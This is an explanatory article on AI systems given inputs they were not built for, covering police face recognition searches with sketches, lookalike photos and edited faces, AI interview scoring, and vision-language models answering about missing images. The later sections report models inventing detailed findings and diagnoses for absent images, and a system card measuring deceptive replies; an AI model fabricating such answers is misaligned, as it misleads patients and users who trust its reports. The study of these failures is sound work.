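# Out-of-distribution inputs from users: AI systems given inputs they were not built for

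## What counts as an input a system was not built for?

Deputies in Washington County, Oregon, once ran a black-and-white police sketch through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, and the search pointed to a man they already suspected, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. In a statement in Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*, the sheriff's office says it has used a sketch only for demonstration and never in an actual case.

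The sketch is one example of a wider problem, in which people give AI systems inputs unlike those the developers had in mind, such as a drawing in place of a photograph, a retouched face, or a scan that failed to upload. Often the system still returns an answer in the usual form, and the operator (the person or organisation that supplies the input and uses the output) acts on it. Machine learning researchers study part of this problem under the name "out-of-distribution detection". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017 and opens with the example of a food classifier, which should reject the selfies that users upload rather than classify them as a dish.

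### What a system is built for

Developers build a machine-learning model by collecting a training set, such as labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and adjusting the model until its outputs fit the labels. The training distribution is the range of inputs in that set and how often each kind occurs. It covers fewer kinds of input than the labels do. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a collection of cat and dog pictures covers particular breeds, poses, backgrounds and lighting, so a dog of a missing breed may lie outside the distribution even though "dog" is one of the available answers.

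A system's intended inputs are those its makers designed, tested and documented it for. Engineers of self-driving vehicles specify them in an "operational design domain", which might set limits on rain or wind speed. Intended inputs can differ from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it for the model to learn it.

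Face recognition software converts each picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. An officer submits a probe image, a picture of an unknown person. The software compares its embedding with those in a gallery, a database of identified faces (Washington County's held more than 300,000 mug shots), and returns a candidate list of the photographs with the closest embeddings. Garvie (2023) notes that this list can contain anything from no photographs to hundreds, depending on the quality of the probe image and the system's settings.

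### Out of distribution and invalid

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlikely to have come from the training distribution. An invalid input is one that gives no proper basis for answering the question asked, because it is of the wrong kind, altered, made up, missing, or a record of something else. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data and whether it is invalid depends on the question, so an input can be OOD, invalid, both, or neither.

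| Input | OOD? | Invalid? |
|---|---|---|
| A police sketch, given to software that matches photographs | Yes | Yes |
| A sound scan from a hospital machine that supplied no training images | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A sharp photograph of the wrong person | No | Yes |
| An ordinary photograph of the person sought | No | No |

The sketch's content is a more basic problem than its style. *Flawed Face Data*, a 2019 Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition, notes that a witness may not remember the shape of a suspect's jaw, but the drawing will still have one. Some of what the software measures is therefore guesswork. The hospital scan doesn't have this problem. A radiologist could read it, and testing can show whether the model can too.

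The photograph of the wrong person is a difficult case because it may be well lit, sharp and just like the training data, yet contain "literally no information about the suspect", as *Flawed Face Data* puts it. Even a very good check would miss such a photograph if it looked only for unusual images. To catch the error, someone would have to know where the picture came from.

Whether an input is out of distribution (OOD) does not determine whether the model answers it correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use the term "scope" for the set of inputs on which a model is correct, and they illustrate how far it can differ from the training distribution. They brightened small photographs from a standard test set and gave them to an image classifier. The classifier labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor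 of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. There is no obvious brightness at which the pictures become OOD, and a detector that rejected everything at factor two would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. The classifier also mislabelled about 6% of the original photographs, which count as in distribution by the usual convention. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong answers it catches, because OOD detection is only a proxy for catching them.

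This seems right for valid inputs but helps less with invalid ones, where an answer can match the truth by luck. The Oregon search pointed to the man the deputies had in mind, but that single result does not make a sketch a sound basis for identifying anyone.

Usage varies enough to cause confusion. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, defines OOD data as input outside the application domain, which is closer to "anything other than the intended input". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out of model scope" when the model's internal representation of it lacks the features the prediction relies on, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. Guérin and colleagues use the same phrase for any input that the model gets wrong.

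### Five kinds of invalid input

An input of the wrong kind is a real record, but not of a type that can be used to answer the question. Examples are the selfie in the food classifier and an abdominal scan in software for chest X-rays. Clinicians check for such inputs before they read an image, and they do not go on to a diagnosis if the checks fail. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) lists these checks as body part, view, imaging method, left or right side, orientation and basic image integrity.

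An altered input began as a proper record and was then changed in a way that affects the answer. Examples include a scan flipped left to right and a suspect's photograph with another man's lips pasted over the mouth, an edit that *Flawed Face Data* found in a New York police presentation. A modest lighting correction usually does not count, because it does not change the answer.

A made-up input is created without any recording of its subject. Examples include police sketches and faces that software generates from other evidence. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, a California detective asked in 2020 for a face recognition search on a 3D face that a company had predicted from DNA.

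A substituted input is a genuine record of the wrong thing, such as a scan from another patient's file. For example, New York detectives used photographs of the actor Woody Harrelson to search for a suspected beer thief because they thought the suspect looked like him.

An input can be missing, as when an image is blank or an upload fails. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, sometimes answer questions about the image anyway. Researchers call such an answer a mirage if it treats a missing or unrelated image as the one asked about. Mirages are hard to spot by reading, since *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable differences between models' descriptions of absent images and their descriptions of real ones. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore asks a model each question twice, with and without the image, and compares the responses. The comparison gives only indirect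 evidence of whether the model used the image when it had one, because the output alone does not show this.

These kinds can overlap. A sketch given to a photo matcher, for example, is both made up and of the wrong kind. They are still worth separating because a remedy for one may leave another largely in place. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), extra training eliminated mirages on blank images, and the remaining errors came from substituted images, which were genuine and of the right kind but not the ones in question.

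### Changes in appearance and changes in meaning

Researchers usually sort OOD inputs by what has changed since training. In a covariate shift, inputs look different but keep the same correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of moving from handwritten to typed characters and from natural images to cartoons. In symbols, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, stays the same.

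In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has no label for. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs and is then shown an airplane. Both available answers are wrong, however well the model tells cats from dogs.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and semantic shift as independent, so an input can show either or both. For a model that learned from photographs of cats and dogs, a drawing of a dog is a covariate shift, a photograph of an airplane is a semantic shift, and a drawing of an airplane is both.

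Semantic shift makes an input invalid, at least where the system must choose from a fixed list. Covariate shift may leave the input valid, in which case refusing it could be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model still works, and semantic shift to test whether it can detect inputs it should not answer. Practical responses also differ, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mentions cleaning up the input, discarding it and retraining the model.

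Whether a system was built for an input depends on the task as much as on the image. A drawing of a dog has enough information to be labelled "dog", because it only has to be recognisable as a dog. But a face search has to identify one individual, and the detail in a sketch is only as accurate as the witness's memory and the artist's drawing.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A refusal, also called abstention or rejection in papers, is a decision to withhold the usual output because of the input. A system that can refuse needs a rule for when to do so. Most detection methods give each input an OOD score, usually higher for more unusual inputs, and treat the input as OOD if its score reaches a threshold. Washington County's search page had no threshold. The programmer who built it left out the confidence scores for matches and had it return five faces every time.

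Such a rule can turn away an input that the system could properly have handled (a false refusal) or let through an invalid input, which the system then answers as if it were valid (a miss). Lowering the threshold generally means more false refusals and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse, so a figure for one error means little without the other. Khan and colleagues gave 17 vision-language models small grids of medical images and asked them to find the image that did not belong or to report that there was none. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right on 68.9% of the tasks with an odd image and 2.9% of those without, so it would flag nearly everything if used to screen scans. Human experts scored 89.4% and 95.7% on the same two kinds of task.

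To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector correctly flags against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input higher than a random normal one.

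Suppose three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the nine ways to pair a normal input with an OOD input, the OOD input scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. No threshold sorts all six inputs correctly. At 0.3, the system refuses the normal input that scored 0.6, and at 0.65, it misses the OOD input that scored 0.4.

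A detector with a high AUROC can still miss some OOD inputs badly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. It obtained an AUROC of 0.97 but still gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are in actual use. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when they are rare. Finally, AUROC depends on which inputs the test counts as normal. A benchmark that sorts images by distribution alone would count a sharp photograph of the wrong person as normal, and a detector would score higher for accepting it.

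### Good faith, attack and change over time

Systems also receive unfamiliar inputs when users do nothing unusual, because conditions change after deployment. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that begin to blur and rain heavier than the designers anticipated. Sometimes the input stays the same but its meaning changes. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a cough with cold-like symptoms, which is usually minor but could have been a coronavirus infection during the pandemic. A detector would not flag the symptoms themselves as unusual. Developers find this kind of decline in accuracy by tracking results over many cases, whereas a sketch or a blank scan requires a decision about that one input before anyone acts on the answer.

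Misuse differs from attack in intent, since an operator acting in good faith wants a correct answer and an attacker wants the system to fail. The operator may have chosen a poor input, or taken the system outside its domain for ordinary reasons, such as importing a car designed for American roads into Britain. Guérin and colleagues define an adversarial attack as modifying an input so that the model errs with high confidence, typically through changes too small for a person to see. Good-faith inputs should be easier to catch in one respect, because nobody has tuned them to evade a check.

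In practice, it is harder to separate inputs meant to fool a system from other inputs. *Flawed Face Data* describes a New York police search in which the suspect's eyes were turned to the side and the software returned no leads. Investigators replaced them with eyes that faced the camera, and the software returned a possible match. They were presumably not trying to fool the software, but editing a picture until the software returns a name is also a kind of search, and it favours pictures that produce a match, whether or not the match is correct.

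## What have police fed into face recognition systems, and what came back?

On April 28, 2017, a surveillance camera in a New York drugstore filmed a man apparently stealing beer. The picture was highly pixelated and showed only part of his face. Detectives submitted it to the New York Police Department's face recognition system and got no useful matches. A detective in the Facial Identification Section, which runs the department's searches, noticed that the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the detectives found sharp pictures of Harrelson on Google and submitted those. They looked for the suspect, rather than Harrelson, in the new list of candidates and picked out someone they believed was a match. The section passed this on to the investigating officers, and police eventually arrested someone for petit larceny.

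Detective Tom Markiewicz described the case in a 2018 presentation. The published account ends with the arrest and leaves open whether the person had taken the beer. The search relied on two resemblances, one that the detective saw between the suspect and Harrelson and one that the software measured between Harrelson and people in the gallery. These may have had little in common, since the detective could have noticed the hairline while the software matched on other features. The only check of the candidates against the evidence was the detectives' own comparison with the still, which had been too poor for the software to use.

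The section also searched with a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to find a man wanted for assault in Brooklyn. How often it did this is unclear. The department counted 3,817 possible matches between October 2011 and April 2017, which led to 2,878 arrests, and it recorded five of the matches as misidentifications. These figures are not broken down by type of probe image, and they leave out any misidentifications that nobody discovered.

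### A photograph from a fake identity card

Unlike the New York detectives, who knew whose face they were searching with, detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, misunderstood which picture had produced the lead that took them to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

Fargo detectives were investigating several bank frauds and had surveillance pictures of a female suspect. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were working on a similar case. They searched with the image on a fake ID, using Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of photographs scraped from the internet, according to Sottile in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*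 (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the match came from the surveillance video or the fake ID. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) says the software matched Lipps to the woman in the video. The chief's version, that the match came from the fake ID, has better support because Lipps's own lawyers agree with it. Her complaint in a lawsuit against the city also gives the fake ID as the source, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

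A fake ID shows whichever face the forger put on it, which may not be the face of the person carrying it. The face on this one could have been the fraudster's, a stranger's or conceivably Lipps's own, copied from the internet, and these accounts don't establish which. If it was hers, the software matched the picture to the right person, and a more accurate search would have led to the same arrest.

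Reason reports that a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photograph, and Lipps became a suspect. Her complaint describes differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman in the video. A judge signed a warrant on July 1, 2025, and police arrested her on July 14. She spent more than five months in custody, part of it while Tennessee resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She left jail on December 24, a day after the detective, prosecutor and judge agreed to dismiss the charges.

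In March 2026, after Zibolski learned which image West Fargo had searched, Fargo police sent the surveillance photographs to a state centre with staff trained in face recognition. The centre returned other potential suspects. It presumably used different software and a different gallery, so the image alone may not explain the different results, but Fargo police could have submitted pictures of the actual suspect from the start. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026.

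### Edited faces

New York's Facial Identification Section also altered pictures of the suspects themselves. Detectives pasted lips from a Google search for "Black Male Model" over one suspect's mouth. They also replaced closed eyes with open ones from Google. When a camera had caught only part of a face, they joined that part to a mirrored copy of it and added pixels to make the result look natural. For a suspect whose face was partly out of view, they made a left cheek and an entire chin with a clone stamp, an editing tool that copies one area of a picture onto another.

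The section called one of its techniques "creating a virtual probe". A detective merges photographs of two people who seem to look alike and searches with the merged image, hoping to find one of them. In one case, an investigator combined the suspect's picture with the head of a person from an earlier case because the two had similar hairlines and foreheads.

New York police and other agencies also used software that builds a 3D model of a face and turns it towards the camera. This is easier to justify than pasting, because mug shots show people from the front and a turned head is hard to compare with them. But the software has to estimate whatever the camera did not see, using the visible part of the face and the measurements of an average one.

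Some in the industry regarded this kind of work as a skill. A white paper from Vigilant Solutions, a company that sells face recognition to police, calls the field "part science and part art". The art is improving poor pictures until the software can return possible matches. The paper's author, a former New York detective, had helped set up the department's face recognition programme.

The software computes one embedding from the whole picture and has no record of which parts came from the camera. Researchers at Georgetown University, who obtained the New York documents through a lawsuit, gave a hypothetical example in which only 60% of the face in the picture is the suspect's, but the software still reports a match at 95% confidence.

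The effect probably depends on the edit. Mirroring half a face adds no information about the missing half, but it may do little harm because faces are roughly symmetrical. Filling a gap with average features could make the face less distinctive and weaken its match to everyone. Pasting in a real person's eyes seems more dangerous because it could pull the embedding towards somebody with similar eyes.

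### Sketches

By 2019, at least half a dozen American police departments permitted face recognition searches on sketches, even though no part of a sketched face comes from a camera. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, told its officers they could search with suspect sketches and "even forensic busts", which are sculpted heads.

Vendors encouraged police to search with sketches. Amazon included Washington County's sketch search in a presentation about what Rekognition could do. Cognitec, a leading supplier to American police, promoted its software for identifying people in "crime scene photos, video stills and sketches". Vigilant offered a tool that creates "a proxy image from a sketch artist or artist rendering", which EFF describes as a way to help face recognition software find a match.

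Tests from the same period gave these claims little support. In 2013, researchers at Michigan State University ran two kinds of sketch through Cognitec's own software, which returned the 200 closest faces from a gallery of 10,000. In 2014, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates commercial face recognition software, tested sketches against a gallery of about 640,000 mug shots and checked the top 50 candidates.

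| Test | What the sketches came from | Right person on the list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan State, forensic sketches | Descriptions | 4.1% | 2% |
| Michigan State, composite sketches | Descriptions | 6.7% | 2% |
| NIST, five most accurate systems | The photograph to be found | 18.5% to 26.7% | 0.008% |

The Michigan State figures are only two to three times what chance would give. In a gallery with equal numbers of men and women, software that could identify only the suspect's sex would reach 4%. NIST's systems did thousands of times better than chance, but NIST still concluded that "sketch searches mostly fail". Even the best system left the right person out of the top 50 in 73.3% of searches, and the fifth best in 81.5%.

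NIST's test was also easy, because an artist had drawn the sketches while looking at the same photographs that the software then had to find. NIST described its results as probably a best case. The two tests used different software and galleries, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, the gap between their results suggests that more information is lost between the witness and the artist than in turning a photograph into a drawing.

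These results are more than a decade old. NIST reported massive gains in accuracy on photographs between 2013 and 2018. Current software may well handle drawings better too, but it can't correct the artist's guesses.

Police who tried sketch searches came to similar conclusions. Markiewicz said that his section had run sketches and that they "do not work". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, doubted the searches would succeed but still allowed them. Los Angeles County's user guide advised officers to use a photograph of a real person, because drawings don't accurately capture precise features.

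Even when the gallery contains a photograph of the right person, a sketch search usually fails to list them. Investigators who realise this lose only some time, but if they pick one of the listed candidates, a reviewer will struggle to catch the mistake because the reviewer has only the sketch to compare the candidate with.

### Faces predicted from DNA

In 2020, a detective at the East Bay Regional Park District Police Department in California asked for a face recognition search on a face predicted solely from crime-scene DNA. Unlike a sketch, the image did not draw on the memory of anyone who had seen the suspect. Parabon NanoLabs, a company in Virginia, had made the prediction, and its report described a man with brown eyes and fair skin. EFF's article on the case says that police ran the image through face recognition software, but the only evidence it describes is the detective's request,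 which comes from police records published by the group Distributed Denial of Secrets. The article describes no candidate list or arrest, so it is uncertain whether anyone carried out the search.

The request broke Parabon's terms of service, according to EFF. According to The Intercept's *How to Build a Human*, Ellen Greytak, Parabon's director of bioinformatics, told Wired in 2024 that the company predicts such things as whether a person of a given sex and ancestry will have wider-set eyes than average, and that "there's no way you can get individual identifications from that".

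Parabon's software predicts a face from a DNA sample, using data from more than 1,000 volunteers. The company applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways a set of data varies, to derive what it considers the five main face shapes. A forensic artist then shades the predicted face. The finished picture shows the person as a young adult of normal weight, whatever their actual age or build, and cannot include scars, tattoos or a hairstyle.

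Specialists doubt that the predicted face shape is reliable. Susan Walsh, who researches DNA and appearance at Indiana University Indianapolis, has built a tool that predicts eye, hair and skin colour, each with about 80% accuracy. She thinks facial structure can't be predicted yet and told The Intercept, "We can't even do a nose right now." Mark Shriver, a Penn State geneticist who did early research behind Parabon's system, thinks the data set is too small. He argues that a thousand people from many populations might be enough to support general conclusions, but not to tell apart individuals from the same population.

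Parabon has not had the system independently validated or peer-reviewed. It cites as proof the 70 composites it has published from cases in which police later identified someone. This is weak evidence, because hundreds of agencies have used the service and Parabon posts only images that its clients have already made public. The police may also have had the right name already. In one of the company's success stories, a 1992 murder in Massachusetts, the wife of the man police later identified had reported him to them in 1993.

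Such a picture may do little to narrow a search. Police in Edmonton, Canada, published a Parabon composite of a Black man in 2022 and withdrew it two days later, after critics objected that it implicated nearly every Black man in the city. Parabon told The Intercept that it had heard of an arrest in the case and that its prediction had been accurate, but the police said they had arrested nobody.

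### Pictures redrawn by AI

Police have more recently used general-purpose AI tools to alter suspect images. In Goodyear, Arizona, the department's artist interviews the witness and draws by hand, then uses tools including ChatGPT to turn the drawing into something like a photograph. The department published two such pictures in one year, one of a man accused of grabbing a student and one of a man who had fired a gun, according to Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*. Both pictures carried a notice that AI had generated the image and it did not depict a real person, and neither led to an arrest.

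The artist told FOX 10 Phoenix in *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* that he got the idea while "playing around with the new update". He put in one of his own drawings, found the result nearly identical to the person he had drawn, and tried more drawings. If he had drawn those people from life, he was testing the software on good likenesses. A drawing based on a witness's description may be a poor likeness, and the software would make it look just as real.

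Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that a sketch's roughness is useful because it conveys how uncertain the witness's memory is. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worries more about pictures with several subtle errors that add up than about pictures that are obviously wrong. The newspaper noticed that Goodyear's first suspect, a man with a thick moustache, closely resembled an AI-generated action figure of the police artist, which the department had posted the day before. The resemblance illustrates how easily such a picture can fit an innocent person, though it does not establish where the suspect's features came from.

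Other departments have started from photographs. The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered picture after a break-in at a speedway. It then took the picture down, and the sheriff ended the practice (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance suspect photos*).

Police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar worth $4,299, and commenters objected that the headstock carried the logo of Squier, a budget brand whose basses sell for around $600. The bass was a Fender. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) reports that a staff member had used AI because the bass looked too blurry, and the tool had added the wrong logo. The manager of the music store in the picture knew what the bass was and could point out the mistake, but nobody can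 do that when the picture shows an unknown suspect.

In these cases police showed the pictures to the public, and the reports mention no face recognition search. Wessler told Phoenix New Times that searching with a sketch is "very much not how that technology works". An AI-redrawn sketch could be worse in one respect, because it would be harder to recognise as an invalid input. A check for unusual images might stop a pencil drawing but let through the same guesswork when it looks like a photograph.

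### Poor photographs of the right person

Some wrongful arrests began with ordinary surveillance pictures. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* recounts the case of Robert Dillon. A Jacksonville sheriff's employee searched with grainy photographs of a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant, and the software returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a lineup, and police arrested him in August 2024. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to police reliance on face recognition. In another case it describes, a bank investigator emailed a security-camera image of a fraud suspect in Maryland to a national mailing list. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of a woman who lived in Oklahoma.

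These were real pictures of the person police were looking for, unlike a sketch or Harrelson's photograph. A ban on sketches, substitutes and pasted features would not have stopped either search, though the pictures may have been too poor in quality to search with.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured how poor image quality affects face recognition. They generated 50,000 synthetic faces and drew from them a gallery of 167 faces and 167 probe images to search for. The gallery contained the same face for 83 of the probes but not for the other 84. They degraded the probes in one respect at a time (contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution) and searched the gallery with ArcFace, an open-source matcher. ArcFace returned every gallery face whose embedding was close enough to the probe's, by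 the threshold its developers recommend. They ran the procedure 256 times.

As the pictures got worse, the software more often failed to return the right face (a false negative), especially with blur and low resolution. It returned wrong faces (false positives) most often when image quality was near normal. These mostly became rarer as the pictures degraded, although low contrast or high brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate. Both errors were more common for women and for Black people, and Black women fared worst.

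Cuellar and colleagues suggest that image degradation works as a natural filter. Blurring a face presumably makes it less similar to every face in the gallery, including the correct match, so fewer faces pass the similarity threshold. This filtering only happens if the system has a threshold. Washington County's search page had none, so it would have shown five faces even for a blurred picture.

The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it about police work. DeepFace, the software package that ran the matcher, normally stops when it cannot find a face in the picture. Cuellar and colleagues switched this check off so that they could process even the worst images, and they acknowledge that this may have lowered accuracy. We therefore can't tell how many of the errors would have been avoided with the check on. Each probe also appears to have been a degraded copy of the gallery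 picture it was supposed to match, whereas police compare surveillance stills with mug shots taken by different cameras on different days.

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions they tested. But the gallery was also tiny, and false positives accumulate with every face searched. If each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a gallery of 167 faces would produce about one false match every 60 searches, while a gallery of 300,000 would produce about 30 per search.

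The experiment also does not show what happens with edited faces. Cuellar and colleagues cite an officer's pasting of features onto a suspect's photograph as an egregious example of misuse, but they did not simulate it. Blur and low resolution only remove information about the right person, while pasting in another person's eyes mixes in information about someone else. The edited picture can also be as sharp as a mug shot, and they found the most false positives in images that sharp. It would then lose whatever protection against false positives the blur had given. Similarly, the New York system returned nothing useful for the pixelated still but a list of names for the photo of Harrelson. To measure the effect, researchers would have to make the same edits to photographs of people whose identities they know and count how often the search returns someone else.

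## What happens when other systems get the wrong input?

In 2021, reporters at MIT Technology Review advertised a made-up job on two products that interview candidates and score them automatically. According to *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, one of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, first answered normally in a phone interview with Curious Thing, which scored her English at 8.5 out of 9. She then retook the interview, answering each question by reading aloud, in German, from the Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. Curious Thing scored her English at 6 out of 9, and did so again when she repeated the test. The other product, MyInterview, records video answers. When she read it the same German text, it rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply.

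MyInterview also gives employers a transcript. The software had transcribed the German as English words, such as "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?" A speech recogniser built for English can only output English words, so it presumably produced the ones that sounded closest to the German. Anyone who read the transcript would have seen that something was wrong, but an employer who only sorted applicants by match score might never open it.

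Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred personality traits from Schellmann's voice, not the content of her answers. That would explain how nonsense could score well, but it would also mean that a candidate's score doesn't depend on whether they answered the question. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation is not a reliable indicator of personality. If he is right, the algorithm's personality scores would be unreliable even for an interview in perfect English.

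Curious Thing's co-founder, Han Xu, replied that this was the first time anyone had tested its system in German. German was therefore outside the product's intended inputs, but the employer could not tell this from the result, because a candidate with mediocre English could also get a 6.

Schellmann has a slight accent and wanted to know how such software would treat people with strong accents or speech disabilities. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (2024), she recalls vendors telling her that if the software could not decipher a candidate, the employer would get an error message and could arrange an alternative, such as a human interviewer. But when she did an interview entirely in German, she got scores. German should be an easy case for such a check, so it seems doubtful that the check would catch a candidate whose speech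 the software can only partly decipher. The mistake could be serious because Curious Thing's customers included Western companies that were hiring call-centre workers abroad and treated English as one of the most important criteria.

In another AI-scored video interview, she answered every question with "I love teamwork" and still got what she calls a pretty high score. A language check would have rejected the German but not these answers.

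Schellmann was testing the software with a made-up job, so nobody was hired or turned down because of these scores. She acknowledges that her tests were neither comprehensive nor academic, and the products may have changed since. But employers use such scores. When she last checked, MyInterview claimed on its website to have handled more than five million interviews. Mark Gray, who has hired for two Danish companies, told MIT Technology Review that he treats the evaluation from a similar product, Retorio, as one data point among many.

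Schellmann and Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, an organisational psychologist, also tried tools that infer personality from social media posts. They submitted their own LinkedIn and X profiles, and one tool gave them almost opposite personalities on the two sites. She reports no scores, so this is an anecdote. Unlike the German test, this one used the input that vendors market the tools for, so the doubt is whether personality can be inferred from posts at all.

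### Questions about images that never arrived

Schellmann chose her unsuitable input, but an input can also go missing without anyone noticing. A patient might ask a chatbot about a photograph of a mole that failed to upload. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) lists ways this could happen in clinical software. A system might fail to retrieve the image, link to a patient's record without the scan, or rely on an AI agent that passes on only a description of the patient. In each case the model receives a question about an image without the image itself. The person asking thinks the model has the image, and a detailed answer gives them no reason to check.

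*MIRAGE*, by researchers at Stanford University, measured how models respond to questions about images when they receive only the text. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, handwriting, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. One question is what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The researchers added no instructions except "Answer based on the image" where a question could pass for a general one, such as a question about the phase of the moon.

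The researchers then had GPT-5 check each reply for any mention of a missing image or sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies with neither. They tested models including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and report average rates above 60%. Course notes from the University of Virginia list rates of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mirage rate excludes replies that describe an imaginary picture with some hesitation, so the models may have invented images even more often.

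The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Each model cited anatomical features to support its answer. A user who saw both replies would know that at least one was wrong, but most users ask only one model.

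Developers often send the same fixed instructions with every request. When the researchers added a typical example, an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, to requests with no image, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The researchers mostly used the models through the interface that companies provide for other software. They found that mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat products, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the rates to similar levels. A line like this could appear when an upload fails, because an app could add it automatically when the user selects a file, even if the file never reaches the model.

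OpenAI found a much lower rate for GPT-5 in its own test, which removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI reported that its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had GPT-5 reason at length before answering, and the test's questions differed from those in Phantom-0. Neither this test nor Phantom-0 seems to give GPT-5's general rate, since the same model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another.

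OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in the company's test with missing images, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up answers more often than earlier models. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this rule cannot explain that the image is missing. Software that passes answers to another program often needs such rules, and a number alone gives a person no description that might make them suspicious.

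OpenAI also monitored the model in trials with real users before its release, and judged it deceptive 1.6% of the time. That figure covers many kinds of deception, including false statements about what a tool returned, and most conversations presumably had no missing input, so it can't be compared with the rates above, which cover only cases where an image was missing.

### Diagnoses without a scan

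*MIRAGE* tested which diagnoses a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. The prompt stated that one image was attached, but none was. The test included 200 runs for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a pathology slide and an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity.

"Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results. But diseases were more common in total, and many were urgent or serious, such as melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get a frightening answer about a harmless mole.

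The wording may have contributed to this, since a request for a "final diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose. The opposite error is also possible and could be more dangerous. GPT-5 answered a Phantom-0 question with a structured report of no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that did not exist. Someone with a collapsed lung might stay at home because of a report like that.

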